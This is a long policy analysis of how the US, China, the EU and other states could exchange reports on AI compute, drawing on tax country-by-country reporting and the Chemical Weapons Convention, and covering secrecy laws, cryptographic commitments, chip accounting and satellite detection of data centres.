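In a May 2024 proposal written for Italy's G7 presidency, Behrens and colleagues suggested placing their Global Compute Registry in a new International Compute Governance Consortium. The registry would cover anyone with a large cluster located or operating in a member state, so it would include a Chinese company's cluster in Canada even if China did not join. Every year the consortium would publish the amount of compute available worldwide and a forecast of its growth. It would also set and regularly revise thresholds for high-risk training, and study how the distribution of compute affects economies, societies and the environment.

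The G7 would help found the consortium, but any country could join, and the members would govern it together. Behrens and colleagues think China and other states outside the G7 need to take part, and they suggest the G20, which includes China and India, as a partner. Their short proposal does not settle how members would vote, who could read entries about named companies, or what would happen if a member reported nothing. They also describe the registry as groundwork for a later organisation that would manage access to compute, so China might well suspect that the data it reported would be used for future export controls.

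Belfield's International AI Agency (2024) would have the same three tasks as the IAEA, which are to develop safety standards, to monitor compliance, and to promote research and the sharing of benefits. He expects it to grow in five phases:

1. National safety institutes test the next generation of models.
2. The institutes build channels for sharing data and carrying out joint tests.
3. Governments agree on common standards at the AI summits.
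4. The agency begins to check compliance, at first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

The agency would monitor companies and clusters directly, whereas a rival scheme by Trager and colleagues would certify whole jurisdictions. The register is part of a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which would require companies to log every transfer of an advanced chip. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list would miss most of the chips Huawei makes for the Chinese market. Participating states would also share limited, aggregated information about the data centres and cloud jobs in their territory, much as they would through a secretariat.

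States outside the founding group could join by aligning their rules with the agency's standards, and those that did not would lose access to advanced chips. Belfield expects the agency to start among American allies, without China, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip export controls, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. His design is therefore more useful for planning a regime among allies than one that includes China from the start.

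Critics of the IAEA analogy object that the major powers agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI. Belfield replies that tests of new models will produce the evidence. The objection is weaker against a body that only compares figures, because governments can want to know each other's computing capacity without agreeing on why it matters.

Most other proposals go well beyond comparing figures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that they generally set lower compute thresholds than existing laws. One draft treaty, by Miotti and Wasil, starts at 10²¹ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reach in about four minutes. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which a network of national safety institutes could pause the development of a model. This would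 avoid the need for a single agency, but governments would still be giving foreign officials power over their companies.

### A working precedent in tax

Tax authorities have run a similar exchange since 2018. Under country-by-country reporting, a multinational group with annual revenue of at least €750 million files one report with the tax authority of its home country. For each country where the group operates, the report lists revenue, profit, tax paid and accrued, capital, accumulated earnings, employees and tangible assets. The home authority then automatically sends the report to the tax authorities of those countries. For example, a Japanese carmaker with subsidiaries in Brazil and Germany files once in Japan, and the Japanese tax authority sends copies to the Brazilian and German authorities.

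Japan sends a company's report to another government only where an exchange relationship with that government is active. Most participating states have signed the same multilateral agreement, which supplies the common legal text, but each names the partners it is willing to exchange reports with. The OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information* page lists every active relationship from sender to receiver, and some run in only one direction. A company can therefore look up which governments will receive its report.

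The rules also limit how authorities may use a report. They may use it to decide which companies to examine more closely, but they may not calculate a tax bill from it alone. Under American rules, the United States will pause all exchanges with a partner that breaks the limits on use or confidentiality.

Companies also benefit from the exchange. If a host country has no active exchange relationship with the parent company's home country, it can sometimes require the local subsidiary to file the whole group's report. KPMG told Chinese companies in *中国国别报告自动交换扩至78地，将减轻走出去企业全球税收遵从负担* (2021) that they could expect fewer such demands abroad because China had gained more exchange partners. A compute regime could copy this rule. If the US government did not forward an American cloud company's report, the host government could demand it from the local subsidiary, which would give the company a reason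 to press the US government to forward it.

Participation has grown steadily. The OECD's *Country-by-country exchange relationships* dates the first automatic exchanges to June 2018. There were more than 1,900 active exchange relationships by that November and more than 2,900 by March 2021. The OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025) counted more than 4,900, with reporting laws in over 120 jurisdictions.

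### China's part in the tax exchange

China has signed the multilateral agreement, and its companies have had to report for financial years since 2016. It had three active exchange relationships in January 2018, according to an early OECD review. Deloitte's *中国已与42个国家建立国别报告信息自动交换关系* (2018) reported 42 that November, and KPMG counted 78 by March 2021.

The United States is not one of China's exchange partners. It has not joined the multilateral agreement and signs separate arrangements instead. In March 2026, a table published by the IRS, the American tax authority, listed signed arrangements with Canada, Japan, Britain, Italy and Germany, and ongoing negotiations with France. It did not list China, although the two countries have had a tax treaty since the 1980s and so already have a legal relationship to build on. This is a bad sign for a joint compute regime, because the most important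 link is missing even for data far less sensitive than compute data.

China's conduct towards its other partners is more encouraging. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting*, a compilation of peer reviews, found in 2019 that China used the common file format and transmission system and met all the conditions on appropriate use. China had accepted a form designed abroad and let other governments review how it applied the rules. The reviewers also found that China had no procedure for checking that the reports it sent contained every mandatory field. It had reserved the right to exempt companies from filing on national security grounds, without making clear how far the exemption extended. China told the reviewers that no company had used the exemption up to March 2019.

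### Why compute is harder to exchange

Compute reports could be more sensitive than tax reports, which contain commercially sensitive data but not military secrets. An American company's tax report would show a Chinese official where the company books its profits. A report on a 100,000-chip cluster could reveal where an American intelligence agency runs its models, or how close a Chinese laboratory is to a new model. Nobody has used the national security exemption for tax reports, but the same exemption could cover a large part of a country's AI compute.

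Tax authorities also have a direct interest in receiving reports, which may help them collect more revenue. A government that receives compute reports gains only knowledge, and it may value this less than keeping its own figures secret, especially if it is ahead and so reveals more than it learns.

The tax system is also slow. Companies have twelve months after the end of a financial year to file, and authorities normally have another three months to pass the reports on. Under these deadlines, foreign governments might not learn of the French developer's run, which ends in March 2027, until the end of March 2029, when the model would probably be obsolete. A compute regime can borrow the pairwise agreements, the common file format and the peer reviews, but it needs deadlines measured in weeks.

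### The EU as one authority

EU members exchange tax reports with each other under an EU directive, but each member, rather than the EU as a whole, makes an arrangement with the United States. Italy signed its arrangement in 2017 and Germany in 2023.

Exchanging compute reports would be much simpler through a single European authority than through 27 national ones. With the EU as one party alongside the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain and China, the regime would need 15 bilateral links. If each member state exchanged reports separately with the outside parties, it would need 145, not counting links inside the EU. The AI Office is the obvious candidate because developers already notify the Commission of their largest models. It would receive European filings, send summaries to the other parties and pass incoming reports to the member states entitled to see them.

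France, Germany and Italy would take part in the negotiations as G7 members but would not report separately from the EU. Otherwise the developer's 20,000 H100s in France would appear in both a French total and a European one. The parties would also have to state whether China's figures include Hong Kong and Macau, because the OECD's *Signatories of the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement* lists Macau separately, with its own signing date in 2020.

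The AI Office could not do all of this under present law. The EU would first need to add chip counts to data centres' energy reports and give the AI Office access to those reports. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, so the AI Office could not compel the French defence ministry to declare a cluster. The EU total would have to exclude such sites unless France volunteered a figure.

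### Linking host states outside the group

A reporting duty that covers companies' operations abroad does not cover locally owned data centres in countries outside the regime. Suppose a Malaysian owner rents 8,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. The developer should declare the rental in Beijing, but no authority in the regime would receive a report from the owner to compare with the declaration.

Malaysia could close this gap without becoming a full party. Under an illustrative link agreement, it would adopt the common form for large data centres on its territory and send the results to the secretariat. It would send the details of each large rental to the authority responsible for the customer, in this example China's. In return, it would receive summaries of what foreign companies declare about their Malaysian sites. Malaysia may otherwise know little about who uses those chips, so the exchange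 would be of some value to it even without other incentives.

Several host states have experience with such arrangements. Malaysia signed the multilateral tax agreement in January 2016, and India, Indonesia and Singapore have tax-reporting arrangements with the United States. Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are missing from the IRS table of these arrangements, and a purely bilateral system could leave the same gaps in compute reporting. Cobham complained about such gaps in *Developing countries’ access to CbCR* in 2017, when only 53 of the nearly 200 jurisdictions where multinationals were likely to operate had signed the multilateral agreement. A link to the secretariat would avoid the problem because each host state would need one agreement instead of six.

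One-way links are also possible, as the tax system shows. A host state might agree to send reports but receive none, which would reassure governments that doubt its ability to protect the reports they send. But it would have little reason to keep sending reports for long, so one-way links are best treated as a temporary step.

### Signs that the exchange is failing

Governments can have an exchange relationship without exchanging any reports. The United States and Jamaica signed a tax-reporting arrangement in July 2017, but almost nine years later the IRS table still listed the date it would start to operate as "TBD". China had 44 active relationships in May 2019, but the OECD's reviewers were still advising it on what to do before its first exchanges, so it had apparently not exchanged any reports yet. France has no signed arrangement with the United States, yet the two governments have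 issued joint statements providing for exchanges for every financial year from 2016 to 2025. The parties to a compute regime should therefore track how many files they receive rather than how many agreements are in force.

Delays are easy to measure if every transmission carries a date. Some delay is normal, especially in the first year, but a pattern is more worrying. If a government sends its routine quarterly reports on time but takes two extra months whenever one of its companies has trained a new flagship model, it is probably withholding the information until it no longer matters.

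Figures that nobody can compare are harder to spot, because the files arrive on time and look complete. Even simple counts can go wrong. The OECD reported over 4,300 active tax relationships in March 2024, but its review of the position a month later gave more than 3,300 (OECD, 2024). The number of relationships grew before and after, which suggests that the lower figure was out of date or a misprint. Compute figures can go wrong in many more ways than a simple count.

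The secretariat could test whether authorities calculate compute the same way by sending them all the same fictional filing once a year and asking for the total. If one authority calculated 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another 1.2 × 10²⁶, they would be using different rules, perhaps because one used 16-bit speeds and the other 8-bit speeds. In real filings, the warning signs would be blank mandatory fields and a growing share of run identifiers that appear in one country's reports but not in the other's.

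## Protecting military and commercial secrets

A government that leaves fields blank or forwards its filings late may be cheating, or it may be protecting information it has good reason to hide. The issue of secrecy has already come up between the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The analyst Paul Triolo then told the American broadcaster VOA that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two governments protected sensitive information. Incidents serious enough to report should be rare, whereas compute reports would arrive every quarter and cover each side's most valuable hardware.

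### What governments and companies fear

A list of data centres could help an adversary choose targets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicts that chip users will object that disclosing locations would help spies and saboteurs. North Korea has had the same worry about its nuclear sites. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, point out that the full declaration the United States wanted would have given it a map of North Korea's weapons programme early in the talks, which it would have kept even if the talks had then collapsed.

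The location of a large data centre is less secret than that of a missile store. American companies advertise their biggest sites, and Epoch AI was able to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. A declaration would reveal details that satellites cannot easily show, such as which of ten similar buildings holds the newest chips. Nuclear disclosures offer some precedent for accepting this risk. Nearly all states disclosed their nuclear energy sites to the IAEA, and Washington and Moscow told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases under three arms control treaties. However, soldiers guard those bases, while most data centres rely on fences and private security.

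Governments also fear that a rival will use the reports for sanctions or export controls. If China declared Nvidia chips that American rules barred it from buying, it would hand over evidence of smuggling. American companies have a similar concern about their own government. Freshfields warned in 2024 that reports under the proposed American rule could become the basis for new export controls, which might also affect companies with nothing to report. The parties could forbid such uses, just as the tax exchange limits what authorities may do with a report, but the ban would be hard to enforce because an official who read that a company in Shenzhen had 8,000 restricted chips could find the same fact in shipping records and cite those instead.

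The third fear is that reporting would reveal military capacity. A national total shows roughly how much compute a government could divert to codebreaking or cyber operations in a crisis. A government that is behind may not want to reveal its weakness, and one that is ahead may not want to give its rival an argument for spending more.

Companies worry mainly about revealing the size and timing of their next model. If a competitor learns that a developer has reserved 100,000 H100s for 60 days from January, it can estimate that the training run will use about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation and end in early March. It can then plan its own launch or a price cut accordingly.

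Developers' current publishing practices suggest that they care a great deal about keeping compute figures confidential. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld details of the hardware and training compute from its technical report, citing competition and safety. Developers that let others download their models have been more open. Meta published the compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek published the 2.8 million chip-hours it used to train V3, but both did so only once the model was finished. A compute figure is most sensitive before the training run, when it reveals the developer's plans. It is much less sensitive after release, though a competitor can still use it to work out how efficiently the developer trains.

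### Where secrecy laws get in the way

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is the best-known legal obstacle to reporting compute data abroad. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a business up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and close it. BIS enforces export controls and the AI Office can impose fines, so either might count as a law-enforcement body, and a Chinese company that gave it data without approval would risk these penalties.

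Article 36 is much less of a problem if companies report only to their own government. It allows the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A joint regime can use this provision if it routes every filing through a national authority. Chinese companies would need approval to answer an international agency that questioned them directly.

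Other Chinese rules restrict what anyone, including officials, may send abroad. Companies need a security assessment before they export "important data". Regulations in force since January 2025 define this partly as data that reach a certain precision and scale and could directly endanger national security if leaked. A list of sites with exact chip counts is more likely to meet that definition than the national total that China's industry ministry already publishes. Under the State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, information can be secret in areas including defence, economic development, and science and technology. The law also requires state bodies to protect data that become secret only when combined, so a list of 300 data centres could be a state secret even if each entry were public. China's government can decide what falls into these categories, so the rules would not prevent it from joining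 the regime, but they give it a lawful reason to refuse almost any reporting field.

American law limits what federal officials can disclose about companies. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business data without legal authority commits a crime. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that an agency's own disclosure rule provides that authority only if Congress gave the agency the power to make the rule. The revoked executive order relied on the Defense Production Act. Under that act, if a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose its information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. Export licence records have their own protection from public release.

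The United States would therefore probably need a new law before it could send abroad any report that names a company. Congress has already passed such a law for taxes, which expressly allows officials to share tax returns with foreign governments under a tax agreement. A national total that reveals no single company's data would raise far fewer problems.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act comes close to what a joint regime needs. It requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and to request only the data they strictly need. It also allows them to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The EU would need such an arrangement with each partner, and the one with China would be the hardest to justify to European companies.

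The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Because the use must be exclusive, if a French developer sells the same system to hospitals and to the army, the Act still applies to the hospitals' version. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a member state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests.

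### Ways to share less than the exact figure

Suppose a fictional country has four large sites with 60,000 H100s between them.

| Site | Region | Owner | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | Cloud company | 24,000 |
| 2 | North | AI developer | 9,000 |
| 3 | South | AI developer | 16,000 |
| 4 | South | Defence ministry | 11,000 |

The simplest protection is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The national authority could see the three commercial entries in full. The secretariat could receive the chip counts and run identifiers without company names, foreign governments could receive totals, and the public could see a single national figure after a one-year delay. This limits the damage from a leak outside the national authority, but it makes the authority a more attractive target for spies.

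Regional totals would show 33,000 H100s in the north and 27,000 in the south, but they hide individual sites only if enough owners contribute. The developer at site 3 knows it has 16,000 chips, so it can subtract them from the southern total and learn that the defence ministry has the other 11,000. Statistical offices avoid this by withholding any total with too few contributors. A rule that every total must cover at least three owners would force this country to merge its two regions.

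Delaying publication protects a country's plans better than its capacity. If the country released its total six months late and its capacity had grown at the recent rate of 2.6 times a year, foreign readers would see 60,000 H100s when the real number was almost 97,000. They could correct for average growth, but would miss a sudden build-up.

The country could also report a range, such as 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the same growth rate, its capacity would double about every nine months, moving it up one range each time. Its partners could follow the trend without learning how many chips arrived in a given quarter.

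A cryptographic commitment lets a government fix its exact figures now and reveal them only if somebody challenges them. The government adds a long random number to its declaration, runs the combined text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and gives its partners the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the text or find a second text that produces the same one. Without the random number, a partner could compute the fingerprint of every chip count from one to a million until one matched.

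Philippe and colleagues arrange the fingerprints in a tree so that a government can reveal one site at a time. In the example, the government combines the fingerprints of sites 1 and 2 into one fingerprint and those of sites 3 and 4 into another. It then combines these two into a top fingerprint, which it gives to its partners. To reveal site 4 later, it supplies the details of site 4, the fingerprint of site 3 and the combined fingerprint of sites 1 and 2. Its partners can then recompute the top fingerprint and check that it matches the one they were given, without learning anything about the other three sites.

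The same method can expose a site that a government left out of its declaration. Philippe and colleagues divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 points, about a mile apart, and give each point its own place in the tree, even if nothing is there. If American satellites spotted a suspicious building, the United States would send the coordinates and North Korea would have to show whether it had declared a site there. If it had not, a special inspection would follow. A rectangle around China would need about eight million points, which a computer can handle. However, each challenge reveals what the challenger's intelligence services have noticed. The parties would also have to limit the number of challenges, or a rival could ask about every point on the map.

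A commitment proves that a figure has not changed, but the figure may have been false from the start. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) addresses this by drawing the data from the inventories that the United States and Russia already keep for their own use. Errors in these inventories would be serious, since they could leave a warhead unaccounted for. Owners of AI chips likewise need accurate records to run the chips and bill for their use, but a government determined to cheat could still commit to a copy with entries removed.

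Governments also need to trust the hash function, because a government that knew of a weakness in it might prepare two declarations with the same fingerprint. Perry combines American and Russian functions so that the result stays secure as long as one of them does. A joint regime could do the same with the American standard and China's SM3. The system also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that hidden data obey a rule without revealing the data. In a compute regime, they could show that hidden site counts add up to the declared total. The team demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, but the method is still a long way from use between rivals.

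### Military and intelligence compute

Exempting military compute would be the easiest option to negotiate but could leave a very large gap. In November 2025, Amazon announced plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for American government customers, some of it for secret and top-secret work. At the ratio of power to computing capacity implied by Epoch AI's world figures, that could run about two million H100-equivalents, as many as Epoch AI estimates for all of China. Much of the capacity will serve civilian agencies or ordinary scientific computing, but a loosely worded exemption could still let one side leave out as much hardware as the other side declares in total.

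The parties could exclude military compute, include it only in national totals, or list military sites without stating their use.

Exclusion lets a developer avoid reporting a run by moving it to an exempt site. The parties could narrow this gap by exempting particular sites instead of purposes, and by ending a site's exemption if it serves commercial customers or trains a model that is later sold. They could also require a report whenever chips move from a declared site to an exempt one, stating how many moved but not where they went. If a country moved 60,000 H100s to exempt sites in a single quarter, its partners would then know about the transfer and could ask for an explanation.

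Including military chips in the national total makes totals more comparable, but nobody outside the government can check the military part. A government could leave out some military chips, or hide a commercial cluster by counting it as military. Partners could also work out the secret military figure by subtracting the commercial chips from the total. In the fictional country, the commercial sites have 49,000 H100s, so an exact total of 60,000 would reveal that the defence ministry has 11,000. If the country reported a range of 50,000 to 100,000, its partners could conclude only that the ministry had between 1,000 and 51,000. A commitment to the full list of sites would keep the government from changing its account after a challenge.

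Listing military sites without stating their use lets partners check the most, because they can compare each entry with satellite images. It also comes closest to giving them a target list, and it doesn't show what a site trains. If the purpose field were blank only for military sites, partners could identify them, so the shared list would have to omit purpose for every site. The list could also give a region instead of an address. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe chips that could prove their general location, without revealing the exact one, by how quickly they respond to servers in known places. However, someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the response.

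A national total that includes military compute, reported as a range and backed by a commitment to the site list, is probably the best of these options for a first agreement. Excluding military compute would make the totals misleading, and listing the sites would require more trust than the parties have. The facility threshold already spares armed forces some difficulty, because the chips in a vehicle or at a small base would fall far below it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months.

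None of these choices would reveal a military training run. A government that mainly fears its rival's military models would learn how much hardware the rival might use for them, but would depend on its intelligence services for anything more. The clearest warning sign that the exemption was being abused would be military capacity growing much faster than commercial capacity, without matching growth in defence budgets.

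### How the Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, companies already report sensitive industrial data that rival governments can read. Its 193 member states include the United States and China. Many chemicals have both ordinary and weapons uses, so companies declare their plants to a national authority, which passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable industrial facilities in 80 countries at the end of 2024.

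The declarations often use ranges. For example, a plant that makes phosgene, a former war gas that the plastics industry uses in bulk, might report that it produced 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes in the past year. That range is much too wide to reveal a company's sales, but the OPCW can use it to identify plants large enough to be worth inspecting.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the treaty, sets the rules for secrecy. The organisation may request only the minimum data it needs, and a state may designate anything it supplies as confidential. Staff see confidential information only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. As far as possible, the organisation stores data in a form that does not directly identify the plant. The most sensitive papers can stay locked up at the plant.

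Even so, the OPCW must routinely give member states the data they need to be sure that others are complying, including annual declarations. Each state must protect what it receives as the classification of the data requires. A secure electronic system can deliver documents up to "Highly Protected", the highest of the three levels, according to an OPCW (2025) update.

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers both military and civilian sites. During an inspection, a government may point out sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under the treaty's rules on managed access, it may also cover displays, remove papers and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. A data centre could similarly protect its work by switching off screens while inspectors count servers.

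A government can declare highly sensitive military holdings to an international body and have them checked without publicly admitting that it has them. Eight states have declared chemical weapons to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and its inspectors have verified that all the declared weapons were destroyed. One of the eight asked the OPCW to keep its name secret, and the OPCW still calls it only "a State Party".

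The OPCW's record on leaks is mixed, though the most serious known case concerned an investigation in Syria rather than industrial data. In May 2019, a website published an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in the town of Douma. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that one former inspector had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected material, and that another had kept discussing such material with staff after leaving. It called the breaches serious but did not establish who had sent the assessment to the website. The two men disputed the organisation's findings on Douma, and their supporters regard them as whistleblowers. A compute secretariat would face the same risk from staff who came to believe it was suppressing the truth.

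Governments can be a greater threat to confidential data than staff. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car parked beside the OPCW's headquarters. Russia was a member state and already had lawful access to much of the organisation's data. A secretariat that held exact chip counts for American and Chinese sites would attract at least as much interest from spies, which is a strong reason to give it only the data it needs.

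The treaty also has a commission of independent experts to settle OPCW disputes over confidentiality. Its 2023–2025 term included a Chinese member. Nobody had asked it to settle a dispute by May 2016, according to the OPCW (2016). *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024) described members still practising on mock cases. Governments may have had few complaints or preferred to settle them privately.

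The Chemical Weapons Convention is only a partial model for a compute regime. It bans a whole class of weapons, which gives its members a shared reason to accept exposure, while a compute regime would ban nothing. Chemical declarations are also annual, and a year-old chip count would be less useful than a year-old figure for phosgene.

### Whether coarse figures are still useful

These protections could defeat the purpose of reporting if data coarse enough for Washington and Beijing to share is too coarse to act on. Whether it is depends on which field of the reporting form is being coarsened. OPCW guidance rates the sensitivity of each item by how much damage its disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give whoever obtained it. The table applies the same criteria to the illustrative reporting form and adds what a foreign government could still do with a coarser version of each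 field.

| Field | Version shared abroad | Still useful for | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity and owner | A code that only the home authority can trace | Adding up one company's filings, if all authorities use the same code | Knowing which company to question |
| Place | Region | Noticing a large shift of hardware | Comparison with satellite images |
| Chip type and number | National total in a range | Comparing countries' capacity | Small hidden stocks |
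| Total FLOP | A range, such as 1 to 3 × 10²⁶ | Counting large runs and reviewing the threshold | Runs that barely cross the threshold |
| Dates | Quarter, after the run ends | Following the pace of development | Early warning |
| Purpose class | National shares, rounded to 10% | Noticing a large shift to internal inference | Any one company's strategy |
| Run identifier | The exact number | Joining reports of the same run | Nothing, because the number is random |

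The objection to coarse reports is strongest for locations, dates and owners. A government that wants to question a developer before a training run begins needs the developer's name and the exact start date. Coarse reports between rivals would not meet this need, although allies could still exchange full details.

The case for exact figures is much weaker for capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so even ranges that double at each step would show the gap clearly and reveal if it closed. Knowing whether a rival has two million chips or 2.1 million would hardly change any decision, and the errors that led to belief in a missile gap were far larger.

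The secretariat needs exact figures to match reports of the same run, but no one else has to see them. If the two companies in the French case reported their 14.4 million chip-hours as a range of 10 to 20 million, their reports would still appear to match a provider's records showing 19 million. The difference of 4.6 million chip-hours is enough for a run of about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Exact figures are not necessarily useful, as the chemical declarations show. For 2023, member states declared 807 transfers of less tightly controlled chemicals above the reporting threshold, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 (70%). By contrast, both the sending and the receiving state had declared 28 of the 29 transfers of the most dangerous chemicals. The treaty requires both states to announce these transfers in advance, which probably helps. For compute, issuing a shared identifier before the run might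 improve data quality more than requiring more precise figures.

After the first year, the parties could test the objection that the figures are too coarse to be useful by asking each national authority which questions it had asked, or which decisions it had changed, because of a foreign report. If no authority could name any, either the objection would be right or nobody would be reading the reports.

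## Checking that the reports are true and complete

A country can keep its exact figure private by reporting a range of 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, but the report misleads its partners if the country has 300,000. Governments therefore need ways to check whether a declared figure is right and whether anything reportable is missing. These checks need different evidence, because an inspector who counts the chips at a declared site learns nothing about undeclared sites.

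Baker and colleagues further divide the search for missing items into two cases. A known data centre may be doing work that its operator never declared, or the authorities may not know that a data centre exists. The fictional French developer could hide a training run by using declared chips and reporting the work as inference, or by using chips that appear in no filing. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

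A company that hides a cluster from its own government also has to hide it from customs officers, tax inspectors and the local electricity supplier. If the government itself is hiding the cluster, other governments have only what they can see from outside and whatever access the agreement gives them. Most of the difficulty between the United States and China comes from this second case.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

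Chip accounting compares the chips a country ought to have with the chips it declares:

Expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

Suppose a country starts the year with 500,000 H100-equivalents. It makes 50,000, imports 400,000, exports 30,000 and scraps 20,000, so it should end the year with 900,000. If its companies declare 780,000, the authority has to explain the other 120,000. Some will be in warehouses and some at sites too small to report. Whatever remains is either undeclared or an error in the trade figures.

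Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, so the expected stock is everything produced minus everything retired. *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) takes its world figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. It had identified the facilities that housed 15% of the total. These "chips" are apparently H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world's compute.

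The 15% figure is out of date. It seems to come from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites. By September 2026, the database covered 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The database's *Methodology* gives 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In about a year, a private research group working mostly from public sources tripled the share of the world's AI compute that it could locate.

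Most of the remaining 54% is missing because of how Epoch AI chooses sites, not because it is hidden. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, concentrates on the United States and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant compute. A government that could ask Amazon and Google for the addresses of their data centres would close much of the gap within a week.

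The ownership of the 15.7 million "traced" chips is also less certain than that word suggests, because nobody followed individual chips. The *Methodology* for the ownership figures starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI then divides that revenue using analysts' estimates and adjusts the result. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from 11% to about 13% because the lower figure implied that Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending had fallen in 2025, which seemed wrong. This method gives a fair idea of how much Meta bought, but it could not detect that 5,000 chips were missing.

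According to *How to Catch a GPU*, further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The paper treats that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. But a single cluster of that size would need about a gigawatt of power and would be among the largest data centres in the world. The million mainly reflects how imprecise the accounts are. For most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom, and an error of 5% in the world total would amount to a million chips.

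Delivery times create an even larger gap. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI assumes that chips are deployed three months after they are sold. If capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, the chips sold in the latest quarter make up about 21% of all chips ever sold, or 4.2 million of the 20.2 million. These chips are in lorries, assembly plants and half-finished data halls, and nobody is hiding them. A joint regime would need a separate line for chips in transit and in storage, because otherwise this gap would mask any caused by dishonest reporting.

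Smuggling distorts national chip counts but doesn't change the world total. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China, so most of the 660,000 smuggled chips it estimates separately are probably among the 3.36 million it lists under "other" owners. An American official who relied on the published ownership figures would place those smuggled chips in the wrong country.

Governments could check reports much better than outside researchers can if they had the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues proposed and it listed serial numbers. The authority would look for chips that a maker had sold but no buyer had declared. Owners would have to prove that they had retired a chip, for example with a recycler's receipt, because otherwise they could easily hide it by reporting it as scrapped. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within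 a year, but they expect the millions of existing chips to be the hard part.

That problem shrinks with time. As *How to Catch a GPU* notes, once every new chip is tracked, governments only need to search for the chips that existed when the agreement began. If capacity keeps growing 2.6 times a year, those older chips will make up about 15% of the total after two years and 6% after three. But a government could keep using them for years.

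A gap in a national account that grows faster than deliveries suggests that chips are leaving the system. An account that balances perfectly every quarter is also suspicious, because real deliveries are never that tidy and someone has probably derived the figures from the expected total.

### What satellites can find

Satellites can find data centres that nobody has reported. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substations. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that this method works reliably down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide the site.

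Cooling explains most of this limit. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinctive outward features.

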